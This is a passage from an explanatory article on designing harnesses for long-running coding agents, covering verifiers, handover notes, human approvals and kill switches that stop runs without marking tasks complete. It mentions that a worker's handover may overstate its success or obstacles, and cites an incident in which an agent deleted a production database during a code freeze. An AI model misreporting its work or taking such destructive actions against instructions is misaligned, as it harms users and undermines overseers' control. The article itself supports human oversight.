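These choices make practical sense. Anthropic says a small model's cost is typically negligible compared with the main agent's. A small model is also fast, whereas running the shop's full test suite after every turn would take hours.

Many projects also have no useful tests. In Anthropic's example, the goal is a change log with an entry for every change merged that week, which a model can judge without a script. OpenAI recommends goals for research too, where exact proof may not be available. OpenAI attaches each goal to the conversation because the relevant files, commands and results are there. The worker already has this context, while a separate verifier would have to collect it again.

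These reasons justify a light check for deciding whether to continue, but they are less convincing for deciding that payment code is finished. The shop could use `/goal` to keep the agent working overnight, then have a protected script decide whether the work is done.

### Handing the run to a person

A run that reports only "budget exceeded" discards much of what the agent learned. The next run starts with the same budget and no record of what failed, so it may repeat the same attempts. A task that needs more than one run's budget may then never finish, however many times the developer reruns it.

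Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of a run's declared limit for the worker to write a handover, because giving it an extra turn at the end would exceed that limit. With a 60-minute limit and a five-minute reserve, the worker stops its main work after 55 minutes and has up to five for the handover. A failed or empty handover doesn't change the run's outcome. Stalled runs get this time too, since an account of what the worker tried is especially useful when it got stuck.

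The handover is still a self-report, and a worker that overstates its success may also overstate the obstacles. The person therefore needs facts from the harness beside it. For the checkout, the record might be:

```
outcome:        budget exhausted, 10 of 10 attempts
last verdict:   rejected, p95 latency 163 ms, target 120 ms
best version:   attempt 6, 158 ms, all correctness tests pass
worker's note:  the card processor takes 150 ms; propose
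                measuring only the shop's share of the time
```

The harness writes everything above the worker's note. The developer can check the claim about the card processor, then change the target or look for a faster processor. A complete log is useful for investigating further, but it can't replace this summary, because few people would read a whole log to find out why a run stopped. DeepSeek, for example, says its harness records everything the model sees, including prompts, tool results and the model's own reasoning.

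Sometimes the harness needs a person to act during a run, for instance to approve a refund. The attempt bound limits only the agent, so it doesn't limit this wait. The harness should save its state and stop spending while it waits, and it should never treat silence as approval. A team that knows nobody will be available can settle some questions beforehand. For example, LangChain's agent can't pause for a review of its goal when no user is present, so LangChain tells users to supply the criteria at the start.

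### Stopping a run without declaring success

A person must be able to stop the run without going through the verifier. A developer who sees an agent deleting orders can't wait for a test suite to finish, and the verifier itself may be broken. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow no time for a handover when a run is killed, because whoever uses the kill switch wants the spending and the changes to stop.

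The switch also has to act on the harness, not just add an instruction to the conversation. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. The agent had acknowledged the instruction not to touch production, but nothing enforced that instruction. If the harness checks the switch only between attempts, the stop may take effect too late when an attempt lasts an hour. Stopping the local program may also leave remote jobs running. A proper stop should interrupt the worker, cancel remote jobs where possible and withdraw the agent's access.

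Stopping a run must not mark its task as complete. If a developer stops a migration to save money and the harness records it as "done", the next step may release code that hasn't passed any gate. Codex and Claude Code both avoid this by letting the user clear a goal without recording it as achieved. Likewise, a verifier that repeatedly returns "not yet" shouldn't be able to keep a run going after a person has ended it.

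The developer may still decide that unfinished work is good enough. If a faster card processor brings checkout down to 125 milliseconds against a target of 120, the shop may be happy to release it. The developer can raise the target to 125 and let the gate check the work again, or accept the result as an exception. Either way, the log should show who made the decision and keep the original rejection, so that nobody later mistakes the result for a pass at 120.
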